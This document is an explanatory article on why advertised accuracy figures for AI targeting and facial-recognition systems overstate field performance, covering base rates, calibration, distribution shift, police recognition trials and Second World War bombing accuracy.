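# Advertised precision and battlefield performance of AI targeting systems

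## What an accuracy figure for a targeting system measures

Targeting systems combine sensors, software and weapons to find things to attack and to hit them. Automatic target recognition software finds and labels military objects in images, video or radar data. Target-recommendation systems use many sources of data to propose people, buildings or vehicles to strike, which a human then approves or rejects. Terminal guidance steers a drone or missile onto a chosen target over the last stretch of its flight. Makers and users quote accuracy figures for all of these, as they did for the bombsights of the 1940s, but the accuracy measured in combat has often been lower. In late 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test in which an experimental recognition program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had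 a 90% Success Rate*, a story on the news site Defense One. The program's confidence scores for its own answers implied 90 per cent.

Those two numbers measure different things, and there are many others, because an attack has several steps and each can have its own figure. *JP 3-60* (2018), the US military's joint manual on targeting, names six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Software now does part of the work in nearly all of them. The Pentagon's main platform for this is Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes computer-vision models that find and label possible targets in live drone and satellite video, and an algorithm that ranks the aircraft or other weapons available for a strike. Analysts still check the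 labels, and the user can order the strike and watch the result from the same screen.

### From the camera to the damage report

Suppose a drone films 100 vehicles in a district. Twenty are army trucks carrying ammunition, which the attacker may lawfully strike, and the other 80 belong to civilians such as farmers and hauliers. In a real war, somebody would have to find this out without relying on the system under test, for instance by walking up to each vehicle. This independent knowledge of what was there is called ground truth, and all the figures below depend on it.

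The first step is sensing. The camera detects one of the army trucks beside a grain store but misses five others inside barns. Coverage is the share of targets in the area that any sensor picked up, in this case 20 of 25, or 80 per cent. The software can only analyse what the sensors recorded, so a developer who tests it on the footage leaves the trucks in the barns out of the accuracy figure.

The next step is detection, in which the software searches the footage and draws a box around whatever it classifies as an army truck. It flags 24 vehicles, including the one by the grain store, and 16 of them are targets. Testers can calculate five percentages from that result.

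| Measure | What it compares | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | real targets, out of everything examined | 20 of 100 = 20% |
| Detection rate ("recall" in machine learning) | targets flagged, out of all real targets | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| False alarm rate | non-targets flagged, out of all non-targets | 8 of 80 = 10% |
| Alert precision ("precision" in machine learning) | correct alerts, out of all alerts | 16 of 24 = 67% |
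| Overall accuracy | correct decisions of either kind, out of everything examined | 88 of 100 = 88% |

A brochure could truthfully advertise a targeting system as 88 per cent accurate, but if 80 per cent of the objects in the test were not targets, a program that never flagged anything would be 80 per cent accurate. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is more useful to someone deciding whether to fire. A system that was 88 per cent accurate on that test could still be wrong in one of every three alerts. Precision also falls as real targets become rarer, even if the software is just as good at recognising targets and rejecting everything else.

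Labelling software usually attaches a score to each label, as Maven's models do according to the website Vision of Humanity. Calibration is how closely these scores match the share of labels that turn out to be right. If the scores are well calibrated, about nine of every ten alerts scored at 90 per cent should be army trucks. Simpson's program was poorly calibrated because of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training or testing and the conditions of use. It was trained on one sensor's oblique view and was then given another's near-vertical view. In Modern War Institute's *The Autonomy Papers* (2025), a collection from the US Military Academy at West Point, Jules Hurst describes a civilian case in which a Google algorithm that easily recognised vehicles on the road made startling errors once the vehicles had flipped over. The same training produces both the label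 and the score, so when the label is wrong, the score can be wrong too.

A truck can be labelled correctly and still not be a lawful target. Under US doctrine, vetting assesses the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, and validation establishes whether the target fits the commander's guidance and the law of war. *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Markham and Schmitt, 2013) sets out the legal test for objects, which requires that the object make an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and that destroying it offer a definite military advantage. These depend on how the object is used, which a picture may not show. If three of the eight wrong alerts are old army trucks that now deliver for a farmers' cooperative, the software has still identified their make and model correctly. A tester who scores labels would count 19 of the 24 alerts as correct,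 or 79 per cent, while one who scores lawful targets would count 16, or 67 per cent.

People then decide which alerts to approve. Jesse Crifasi, in the same Modern War Institute collection, argues that software should assist with rules of engagement, proportionality and military necessity but that commanders must keep the decision. Suppose the reviewers reject four of the eight wrong alerts and approve the other 20 alerts, of which 16 are real targets. They have agreed with the software on 20 of 24 alerts, or 83 per cent, but that figure would reach 100 if they checked nothing. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, raises the agreement rate and lets more errors through.

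CSIS's figures for Maven concern speed and staffing. With Maven's help, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people matched the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that drew on more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or judgement, but gives no error rate to support this. Crifasi also lists time as the most compelling measure of AI in targeting. An Air Force exercise suggests that time alone doesn't show whether the output is usable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* reports that AI tools drew up ten strike plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took some 16 minutes to produce three, but not all of the AI plans would have worked.

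Once the reviewers approve the truck by the grain store, the accuracy of the weapon fired at it is usually given as circular error probable. The US Department of Defense's glossary entry *circular error probable* defines this as the radius of a circle within which half of the projectiles should fall. The circle is ordinarily centred on the aim point. If ten of 20 missiles land within three metres of their aim points, the circular error probable is three metres, wherever the other ten land.

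When misses scatter evenly in all directions on a bell curve, the chance of landing within a distance r of the aim point is 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²), where CEP is the circular error probable. Markham and Schmitt put the CEP of a B-17 bomber in the Second World War at roughly 3,300 feet, which gives each bomb about one chance in 4,400 of falling within 60 feet of the aim point. They also say it took about 9,000 bombs to have a high probability of destroying a small target. On the same assumptions, that many bombs would give an 87 per cent chance of at least one landing within 60 feet. The modern Joint Direct Attack Munition, a guidance kit that fits onto an ordinary bomb, has a CEP of under 20 feet, which gives a single bomb a better than 99 per cent chance of landing that close.

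A precision-guided weapon needs target coordinates as accurate as its guidance. *Integrated Fire Support* (2004), a report of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called for sensors whose error in locating a target is comparable to the weapon's guidance error. If the coordinates for a truck are off by 300 feet, a bomb that lands within 20 feet of those coordinates will still miss the truck by hundreds of feet.

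Kill probability is the share of shots fired that destroy their target. Suppose an attacker sends 20 drones with terminal guidance, one for each approved vehicle. Jamming stops three before the guidance software locks on, and 15 of the other 17 destroy the vehicle they lock on to. The kill probability is 15 of 20, or 75 per cent. A manufacturer that counts only the drones that locked on can quote 15 of 17, or 88 per cent.

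Battle damage assessment is the official judgement, after a strike, of what the weapons hit and how badly they damaged it. Maven shows the user video of the strike's effects, and Crifasi would add software that helps to estimate the damage. *JP 3-60* calls for a first report, usually based on a single source, within one to two hours of receiving information, and a fuller one in four to six hours. It warns that camouflage and deception can distort the picture. In the example, each drone's camera goes dead on impact, so the analysts count all 17 drones that reached a vehicle as kills, and the command announces 17 of 20 destroyed, or 85 per cent. The 17 include the truck by the grain store, which has scorch marks and a broken windscreen but is driven away by its crew the same night.

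The manual also allows analysts to estimate a strike's effects when no evidence has come in, using past strikes and tables of weapon effects, and to correct the estimate later. An early success rate for a campaign may therefore be based partly on the weapon's predicted performance.

### Two meanings of "precise"

The drones in the example destroyed 12 of the 16 army trucks and three of the four civilian vehicles they attacked. The kill probability is 75 per cent in both cases, because it measures how often the weapon destroys whatever it is aimed at.

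"Precise" can mean that a weapon landed where it was aimed or that the aim point was the right thing to hit, so a claim of precision cannot be checked until the term is defined. Writers disagree on which meaning to call precision. Markham and Schmitt use "accuracy" for a weapon's capacity to strike its aim point and "precision" for the whole process of locating and identifying a target, striking it in time and checking the effect. The Strategy Bridge's *Targeting Clausewitzian Judgments* reverses the terms, using "precision" for hitting what one aimed at and "accuracy" for having aimed at the right thing.

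Markham and Schmitt give an example from the war in Afghanistan, where US aircraft twice attacked warehouses of the International Committee of the Red Cross by mistake, although the missiles landed exactly where the crews had aimed them.

A similar failure came on 7 May 1999, when a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, Hamre (1999), then deputy secretary of defense, told a congressional committee that the bomber crew had followed its orders exactly. The intended target, the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency, was legitimate. But an analyst had used an unsuitable technique to locate it on a map made for another purpose, and had placed it in the embassy's building. Senior officers then weighed the target's military value and the risk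 of unintended damage but, as usual, assumed the location was correct. The target folder did not explain how the analyst had found it. CIA director George Tenet added that none of the military or intelligence databases for validating targets held the embassy's correct location. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also discusses database failures in its account of the 2026 strike that hit a school in Iran.

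The reverse failure, missing a correctly identified target, is older. A B-17 crew could aim at the right factory and still miss it, since half of its bombs would land more than 3,300 feet away.

### What to ask of a quoted figure

Hamre's testimony also contains an accuracy figure. The system for locating targets, Hamre said, had "worked well for 99.9 percent of the targets".

An accuracy figure depends on what is counted and the total it is divided by. Hamre counted one misplaced target among some 900. The same campaign produced 30 known instances of unintended damage, or one for every 30 targets and one for every 800 bombs and missiles. In ten of those 30, the weapon damaged its intended target and also killed civilians, so all ten would be successes in a record of hits and misses.

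The Pentagon did the counting itself, and Hamre acknowledged that the reviewers were the same people who had fought the campaign. They had records no outsider had, but also an interest in the result.

Accuracy can vary greatly with conditions. Hamre explained that analysts can easily find a rail yard or an oil refinery in a picture, but that an office building in a large city is much harder to find. One percentage for all 900 targets is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on office buildings. For recognition software, the conditions include the sensor, the viewing angle and the operators. A developer's laboratory test will seldom give the same number as an operational test, in which ordinary users try the system in conditions meant to resemble combat. Hurst advises that operators should know roughly how accurate an algorithm is in each kind of scenario, so that they do not defer to it where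 it is likely to fail.

The 99.9 per cent was the share of targets for which no location error had come to light by July 1999. The Pentagon knew within hours that it had bombed the wrong building, but that building was an embassy, and the same mistake with an ordinary office block might have been recorded as a hit. Hamre mentioned no inspection of the other 899 targets, and the department had not yet worked out whether a person or a machine was at fault in 14 of the 30 known incidents.

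## Why a correct test score can mislead in the field: the arithmetic

A developer can test a targeting system fairly, report the score honestly and still give a commander the wrong idea of how well it will work in a war. For example, targets may be much rarer in the field than in the test, or the enemy may start hiding them. Simple arithmetic can show how most of these effects work.

### When targets are rare

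Suppose a recognition program has a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, so it flags nine in ten real targets and one in 100 of everything else. A tester runs it on 100,000 vehicles, half of them targets. The program gives 45,000 correct alerts and 500 false ones, so its alert precision is 45,000 out of 45,500, or about 99 per cent.

An army then uses the program to search a province with another 100,000 vehicles, of which one in 1,000 is a target. The program flags 90 of the 100 targets. It also flags 999 of the other 99,900 vehicles, or 1 per cent. Precision is now 90 out of 1,089, or about 8 per cent, although the program's error rates are the same as in the test.

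For the general formula, call the base rate b, the detection rate d and the false alarm rate f. Out of N vehicles, b × N are targets, and the program correctly flags d × b × N of them. The other (1 − b) × N are not targets, and it wrongly flags f × (1 − b) × N. Dividing the correct alerts by all the alerts cancels N and leaves:

precision = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

| Base rate | Correct alerts per 100,000 vehicles | False alerts per 100,000 vehicles | Alert precision |
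|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 45,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8% |

A better detection rate hardly improves precision when targets are rare. If the program found every target in the province, its precision would rise only from 8 to 9 per cent. Cutting the false alarm rate to one in 10,000 would raise precision to 90 per cent.

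Police face recognition is a useful parallel because forces publish how many faces their cameras scan and how many alerts follow. The cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, reports a test of one such system on video of 401 volunteers walking through London crowds. With 18,000 faces on the watchlist, the system had a detection rate of 89 per cent and a false alarm rate of 0.017 per cent. By the formula, if one passer-by in 1,000 is on the list, about 84 per cent of alerts will be correct. At one in 10,000 the figure is about 34 per cent, and at one in 100,000 about 5 per cent. The false alarm rate also grows in proportion to the watchlist, because each passer-by has more chances of resembling somebody on it.

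Two British police forces have had nearly the same false alarm rate when using facial recognition, but very different shares of their alerts were correct. London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, according to a briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science office. The force counted 2,067 of them (99.5 per cent) as true, and its false alarm rate was 0.0003 per cent of the faces scanned. The British Transport Police, who cover the railways, had scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations by June 2026, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a post by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against surveillance. Their false alarm rate was also about 0.0003 per cent.

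A single alert is too few to measure precision. But Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the trial went on to scan more than 500,000 faces, at a cost of £320,000, without leading directly to an arrest. Either few wanted people passed the cameras or the system missed them, and we can't tell which from the false alarm rate.

### What to divide the errors by

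The Met's earlier trials produced two accuracy figures that seem to contradict each other, though both describe the same six deployments. In *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, Thompson (2019) reports that the force put the error rate at 0.1 per cent, while University of Essex researchers found that only eight of 42 matches were correct.

For their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) sat in the control rooms and followed each alert to its end. Of the 46 alerts, they left out three that came before officers were in place on the street and one that repeated an earlier match of the same person. Officers rejected 16 of the remaining 42 as not credible and tried to stop the person in the other 26. Four people disappeared into the crowd. Identity checks on the other 22 showed that the system had been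 right about eight and wrong about 14.

| What the figure compares | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts confirmed as correct, out of all alerts | 8 of 42 | 19% |
| Alerts confirmed as correct, out of people stopped | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Alerts that officers rejected, out of all alerts | 16 of 42 | 38% |
| Wrong alerts, out of all faces scanned | the Met's figure | 0.1% |

Researchers who evaluated a similar trial in South Wales defined false positives as the alerts that officers rejected, which is why the table includes that percentage. It depends on officers correctly judging which alerts were wrong. In London their judgment was unreliable, since only eight of the 26 alerts they believed turned out to be right.

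The Essex figure is sound, with one qualification. Fussey and Murray warn that eight is only the number of correct matches they could verify. News reports gave an 81 per cent error rate, which counts the 20 unresolved alerts as mistakes. If the system was right about all four people who got away, it was correct in 12 of 42 cases, or 29 per cent. If the officers were also wrong to reject the other 16, which is very unlikely, it was correct in 67 per cent.

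The police figure is also plausible. In the blog post *Facial recognition*, Lumley (2019), a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, notes that the number of errors could be 14, 18 or 34, depending on how the unresolved alerts are treated. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the cameras would have scanned roughly 14,000, 18,000 or 34,000 faces, about what one would expect from six deployments. Lumley objects that by this measure the police would have done better without the software, because they would have made no errors.

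From the Met's figure, an innocent passer-by can learn that their chance of setting off a false alert is about one in 1,000. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs the precision instead, which is the share of alerts that are correct. Neither figure accounts for the wanted people who walked past without setting off an alert.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about driverless cars, where a count of crashes means little without the number of miles driven. Drone footage leaves even more room for choice, because there is no natural way to count the things in a picture that are not tanks. A developer could count every other vehicle, every building or every patch of field. Filming more empty ground will make the false alarm rate look lower.

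### Several steps in a row

An attack succeeds only if several steps go right. Suppose there are five, from the camera to the weapon's flight, and each works 95 per cent of the time. If a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of failure at another, the chance that all five work is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise 95 per cent for every component of a system that fails in nearly one attack in four. If field conditions lower each step's success rate to 90 per cent, the system's success rate drops to 59 per cent.

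In practice, different steps tend to fail on the same targets. Fog that hides a truck from the camera also makes the truck harder to label and harder for a drone to follow. If all five steps fail on the same 5 per cent of targets, the chain works 95 per cent of the time. If they always fail on different targets, the failures add up to 25 per cent and the chain works 75 per cent of the time. The 77 per cent found by multiplying is therefore close to the worst case, and a chain whose errors overlap does better. Multiplying gives the exact answer only if the testers measured each step on the cases that had come through all the earlier steps.

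When one step is meant to catch another's errors, it does harm if both tend to make the same ones. Suppose software mislabels 5 per cent of vehicles and a human reviewer catches nine in ten mistakes. If the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the software's, 0.5 per cent of vehicles end up mislabelled. But a reviewer looking at the same blurred picture will probably miss many of the same mistakes, and in the worst case all 5 per cent get through. Similarly, the databases behind the Belgrade embassy bombing all lacked the embassy's correct location, so checking several was no safer than checking one.

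If the army in the province acted only on vehicles that the program flagged on two separate looks, and the two results were independent, precision would rise from 8 to 89 per cent, but the army would find 81 of the 100 targets instead of 90. If the program makes the same mistake each time it sees the same vehicle, the second look adds nothing.

### Too few trials

A company whose drone hits its target in 20 trials out of 20 may want to advertise a success rate of 100 per cent, but the drone could still fail 14 per cent of the time. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − p)^20, which is 5 per cent when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 0.139. A drone that fails 14 per cent of the time would therefore get a perfect score in about one such test out of 20. After a perfect score, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is no higher than about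 14 per cent. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this limit, here 15 per cent. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 per cent with the same confidence would take 299 successes in a row.

Buyers also tend to hear about the best results. If eight companies each build a drone that fails one time in ten, and each company runs 20 trials, the chance that at least one of them gets a perfect score is nearly two in three.

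The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Twenty flights at the same tank on the same clear morning are good evidence of how the system performs against that tank in those conditions, but much weaker evidence of how it performs against other tanks in the rain.

The result of a large test can also depend on very few false alarms. The National Physical Laboratory tested the Corsight system against 180,000 faces and divided the false alarm rate by ten to estimate the rate for a list of 18,000. At the setting that produced the published rate of 0.017 per cent, only three volunteers had set off a false alarm. The laboratory said this was too few to compare false alarms between ethnic groups.

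Even a small sample can be informative if the result is lopsided enough. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people, which the force attributed to a very small sample. Unless Black people made up about half or more of the faces scanned, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten less than one time in 20. The cause could be the software or the make-up of the watchlist, which also affects who sets off false alerts.

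### When conditions change

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines three forms of distribution shift. In its notation, x is the input, such as a picture, and y is the correct label.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of a label given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision program that learned from daytime pictures and then has to work at night. Fog, a blurred lens or a new country can have the same effect. Suppose a program recognises 98 per cent of tanks in the open and 60 per cent of tanks among trees. If nine in ten of the tanks in the test were in the open, the test score will be 94 per cent. If seven in ten of the enemy's tanks are among trees, the program will recognise 71 per cent of them.

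In a label shift, the mix of targets and non-targets, p(y), changes, but each kind of object looks the same as before, so p(x|y) does not change. The province with one target in 1,000 vehicles is a pure case, because precision fell sharply while the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same. The mix can also change because a new kind of object appears, and a program with a fixed list of labels has to give it one of the existing labels.

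In a concept shift, the correct labels for the pictures, p(y|x), change while the distribution of pictures, p(x), stays the same. If an army starts moving ammunition in bread vans, the software may recognise bread vans as well as before, but the correct label for some of them has changed. A sharper camera wouldn't help, because the vans look the same.

Most published figures cover a narrow range of conditions. The National Physical Laboratory found that the Corsight system's detection rate ranged from 84 per cent on one day in Oxford Street to 93 per cent on another in Piccadilly Circus, and every day of filming was bright and sunny. POST cites a finding that the error rate of live face recognition rises by up to 9.3 per cent outside a testing environment.

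Weather can make targets harder to detect by chance, and an enemy will do so deliberately. Soldiers who learn that drones find tanks easily in the open will move their tanks under trees, cover them with nets or wait for fog. A test score is an average over conditions the tester chose, but in war the enemy chooses many of the conditions and will look for those in which the software does worst. In the example above, an enemy who moves every tank into the woods lowers the detection rate to 60 per cent.

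Decoys lower precision by adding false alerts. Among 100 tanks and 100 other vehicles, the original program gives 90 correct alerts and one false one, a precision of 99 per cent. If the enemy adds 200 decoys and the program flags 80 per cent of them as tanks, there are 160 more false alerts and precision drops to 36 per cent. The attacker's own success can also lower precision. As an air campaign destroys targets, the remaining ones become rarer among the civilian vehicles, so a larger share of the alerts is wrong even if the enemy does nothing.

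Concealment has limits, because tanks kept under nets and trees are harder to use, and loading ammunition into bread vans exposes every bread van to attack. The attacker can also retrain the software on new pictures. A figure from the first month of a war may therefore be too high or too low a year later, depending on which side has adapted faster. British police have a milder version of this problem, because they generally have to tell the public when they use live face recognition, and anyone who sees the sign can cover their face or take another street.

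### Confidence scores

Changed conditions also spoil a system's calibration. If only the mix of targets and non-targets has changed, anyone who knows the new base rate can correct the scores. Suppose a program gives a vehicle a score of 90 per cent, and that this was accurate in a test where half the vehicles were targets. The odds that the vehicle was a target began at 1 to 1, and the evidence in the picture raised them to 9 to 1. In the province the odds begin at 1 to 999, and the same evidence raises them to 9 to 999. The program still shows a score of 90 per cent, but the chance that the vehicle is a target is about 0.9 per cent.

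In a war, nobody knows the base rate to put into that correction. Changes in the pictures, such as the new viewing angle that caused errors in the Air Force's experimental program, have no simple correction. After a concept shift, the scores can stay the same while the answers become wrong.

Engineers can add a separate detector that warns the user when an input looks unlike the training data. One early method treats a low top score as the warning sign, which fails whenever the program is confidently wrong. Hodge and colleagues advise developers to set targets for the detector's true and false alarm rates. They also cite experiments in which errors in the training labels made such detectors worse, and many could not tell a familiar object with the wrong label from an unfamiliar one. The base-rate formula applies to these detectors as it does to any other alarm.

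### How large the effects are in practice

Every calculation here depends on its inputs, and changing the base rate alone lowered precision from 99 to 8 per cent. Somebody has to supply the base rate in a particular war, the number of decoys and the share of errors that a reviewer catches, because they can't be worked out by arithmetic alone.

A test score can also overstate the number of errors in the field. The National Physical Laboratory had earlier tested the algorithm that the Metropolitan Police uses and found a false alarm rate of 0.017 per cent, according to Counter Terror Business' *Research investigates use of Live Facial Recognition in Met*. At that rate, three million faces would produce about 510 false alerts. The force counted ten, according to its 2025 announcement, *Live facial recognition helping to make the capital safer*. A shorter watchlist or a stricter alert threshold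 could explain much of the gap.

Some of it may come from how officers keep records. Big Brother Watch has seen people set off alerts and walk on without being stopped, and officers recorded some of them as true matches. The alerts in 2024–25 led to 962 arrests, so if each arrest followed a different correct alert, at least 46 per cent of the alerts were correct. Identity checks would have to account for the rest. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists confirmed and unconfirmed matches separately, so readers can see how many are in doubt. On 12 December 2025 the force's cameras in the city centre scanned 40,766 faces and gave 15 alerts, of which it listed 13 as confirmed true matches and two as unconfirmed.

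A police officer can settle most doubts about an alert by asking the person for identification. Settling doubts about a bombed building requires finding out who was in it and what they used it for, often in territory the attacker does not control.

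## Bombing reports checked against photographs, 1941 to 1945

For most of the Second World War, the British and American air forces had to judge their accuracy from the air, because they could not send anyone to inspect the German towns they had bombed. In the summer of 1941 a British civil servant compared 633 photographs from night raids with the crews' reports of where they had been, and found that most of the reports were wrong. American bombers joined the campaign a year later with a bombsight famous for its precision, but most of their bombs landed far from the aim point.

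### The Norden bombsight

A falling bomb keeps moving forward, so a bomber has to release it well before reaching the target. In an example from *Daylight Precision Bombing* (Correll, 2008), a B-17 flying at 160 miles an hour at 23,000 feet must drop a 600-pound bomb 8,875 feet short of the target, and the bomb takes 38 seconds to land. If the crew's figures are wrong by two miles an hour for speed and 25 feet for height, the bomb misses by 115 feet. Nearly all of that error comes from the speed, since two miles an hour for 38 seconds is about 111 feet.

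Older bombsights depended on the crew's estimate of the wind to work out the aircraft's speed over the ground. The Norden, which Carl Norden developed for the US Navy, measured that speed during the attack. The bombardier entered the height, the airspeed and a setting for the type of bomb, then found the target in a telescope. A mechanical computer turned a prism inside the telescope at a rate calculated to keep the target still. If the target drifted off the crosshairs, the bombardier adjusted the settings until the drift stopped. The computer then had the true speed and heading. It calculated the release angle and dropped the bombs when the line of sight reached it. Gyroscopes kept the sight level, and a link to the autopilot let the bombardier steer the aircraft on its final run.

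In 1940 Theodore Barth, the president of Norden's company, said the firm did not regard a 15-foot square as "a very difficult target to hit" from 30,000 feet. People also said that the Norden bombsight could put a bomb in a pickle barrel. In pre-war tests its circular error probable (CEP) was about 150 feet. The average error of US bombardiers in everyday practice in 1940 was 400 feet, from half the height Barth cited. If that average is taken as the CEP, about one bomb in 3,200 would hit his 15-foot square.

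The officers who planned the air war did not rely on advertised accuracy. Their 1941 plan gave a bomber at 20,000 feet a 1.2 per cent chance of hitting a 100-foot square, so they allowed about 220 bombers for a 90 per cent chance of destroying it. The next year's plan was more cautious. In *AWPD 42 Tab C*, one of its annexes, the planners assumed an average error of 1,000 feet from 20,000 feet and added 15 per cent to the force for aircraft that would be shot down or fail to find the target. They expected half of the 1,728 bombs aimed at one German power station to land within 1,000 feet of the aim point.

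Bombing was less accurate in combat than the cautious plan had assumed. The air forces counted a bomb as landing in "the target area" if it fell within 1,000 feet of the aim point. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), only about 20 per cent of the bombs aimed at precision targets landed in that area. The Secretary of War set up the Survey in 1944, and its staff of civilians and soldiers examined several hundred German plants, cities and areas. The table lists the Survey's figures alongside others for the Eighth Air Force, the main American bomber force in England. The last column gives the CEP each share would imply if misses followed a bell curve.

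| Bombing | Share within 1,000 feet | Implied CEP |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the 1942 plan | 50% | 1,000 feet |
| Eighth Air Force, October 1942 | under 15% | over 2,000 feet |
| Eighth Air Force, 1943 | 16% | 2,000 feet |
| Eighth Air Force, October 1944 | over 60% | under 900 feet |
| Best month, February 1945 | 70% | 760 feet |
| Precision targets, war as a whole | about 20% | 1,800 feet |

The figures for October 1942 and October 1944 come from *An Eighth Air Force Bombardier Looks Back at Operations Analysis*, and the 1943 figure comes from Correll.

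These figures don't all agree. Correll also puts the average error in 1943 at 1,200 feet. If the errors followed a bell curve, that would place 38 per cent of the bombs inside the circle instead of 16, possibly because the average left out bombs that went far astray. For the whole war, Correll gives the Eighth Air Force 31.8 per cent, well above the Survey's 20, though the two figures may not cover the same missions. Markham and Schmitt's CEP of 3,300 feet for the B-17 is higher than any of these shares would imply. By all of these figures, the error in combat was several times the error in practice bombing.

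Most bombs that landed in the target area also missed their targets. The target area was a circle with a radius of 1,000 feet, while the standard 500-pound bomb had a lethal radius of 60 to 90 feet. The circle was therefore more than 120 times the area that one bomb could wreck.

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey blamed conditions that were absent from the practice range. Cloud, fog, smoke screens and industrial haze hid the targets. Anti-aircraft fire forced crews to spend as little time as possible near them. Wartime training was short. German fighters made the bombers fly in tight formations for protection, and a formation's bombs fall in a pattern too large to fit entirely on a small factory.

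Colonel Curtis LeMay, who commanded a bomb group in the Eighth Air Force, put his best bombardiers in the lead aircraft of a formation and had the other aircraft release their bombs when the leader did. This made good use of the few skilled bombardiers, but one person's mistake could send the whole formation's bombs to the wrong place.

Bombing was much less accurate from greater heights, even on clear days. *B-29 high altitude accuracy*, a discussion on an aviation forum, quotes an Eighth Air Force report on bombing by B-17s in good visibility from September to December 1944. The share of bombs that fell within 1,000 feet of the aim point was 66.6 per cent from 12,000 feet or below, 44.8 per cent from 18,000 to 20,900 feet, and 31.7 per cent from 24,000 feet or above. Anti-aircraft fire may explain some of this difference, since crews had more reason to fly high where the guns were dangerous.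 The report also casts doubt on the figure of over 60 per cent for October 1944, because even in good weather B-17s did that well only from below 15,000 feet, and the Eighth Air Force bombed from 21,000 feet on average.

Over Japan, winds above 25,000 feet could add as much as 250 miles an hour to an aircraft's ground speed. The Norden bombsight's designers had not allowed for such winds, and the sight could not correct for them.

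### The Butt Report

Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) had also expected to bomb accurately by day. The British official history, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), records that pre-war planners expected an average daylight error of no more than 300 yards, even from high altitude. The same planners doubted that night bombing could achieve much against precise targets. On 18 December 1939, German fighters and guns destroyed 12 of the 22 bombers that reached the German coast on a daylight raid. After losses like these, Bomber Command, the RAF's bomber force, switched to bombing mostly at night.

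At first, Bomber Command's only evidence of success was the word of its returning crews. Photographs then showed that some oil plants it claimed to have put out of action were undamaged and working, according to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963). By 1941 the RAF was fitting bombers with cameras that took a picture when the bombs were released. If something on the ground is recognisable, such a picture shows quite accurately where the aircraft was, but it does not show what the bombs hit.

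Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, asked for an investigation, and David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet Secretariat, carried it out. He compared 633 photographs from raids between 2 June and 25 July 1941 with the crews' claims. He counted an aircraft as successful if it had come within five miles of its target, which is a generous test because a circle of that radius covers 79 square miles. The results were circulated on 18 August.

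| Aircraft recorded as attacking their target | Share within five miles |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 3 |
| Over French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Over Germany | 1 in 4 |
| Over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region | 1 in 10 |
| Under a full moon | 2 in 5 |
| Under a new moon | 1 in 15 |

Haze and anti-aircraft fire also made the results much worse, as War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* notes.

Even these shares overstated accuracy, because Butt divided by the number of aircraft recorded as attacking. The total left out crews who turned back with engine trouble, met bad weather or never found the target, although failing to find the target was an error Butt was trying to measure. If 100 bombers set out, 67 reported an attack and a third of those came within five miles, the success rate for all bombers sent out was 22 in 100. Butt warned that the share of all sorties was below one in three. A much lower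 figure, 5 per cent of all bombers sent out, has since circulated. It is hard to believe, because with Butt's ratio it would mean that only about 15 bombers in every 100 had reported an attack.

Crews could be this wrong without lying, because most worked out their position from speed, heading and flying time, then looked for the target in the dark. In a sample of 178 sorties from 1941 described by the Air Ministry, navigators completed 61 per cent without fixing the aircraft's position once. Radio fixes were wrong by an average of 20.8 miles.

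### The air staff's reply

Senior RAF commanders objected that Butt's statistics were faulty. But the sample was large enough that, if the photographs were typical, chance would shift a result of one in three by only about four percentage points either way. The result could still have been misleading if the aircraft with cameras had flown on worse nights than the others or carried weaker crews, but a later check gave much the same answer. In three raids on the port of Stettin that September, about 70 per cent of the successful photographs that crews believed they had taken over the city were taken more than four miles from its centre. On 1 October Bomber Command sent aircraft to Karlsruhe and Stuttgart, and they were reported over 27 other towns, from Aachen on the Belgian border to Chemnitz in the east.

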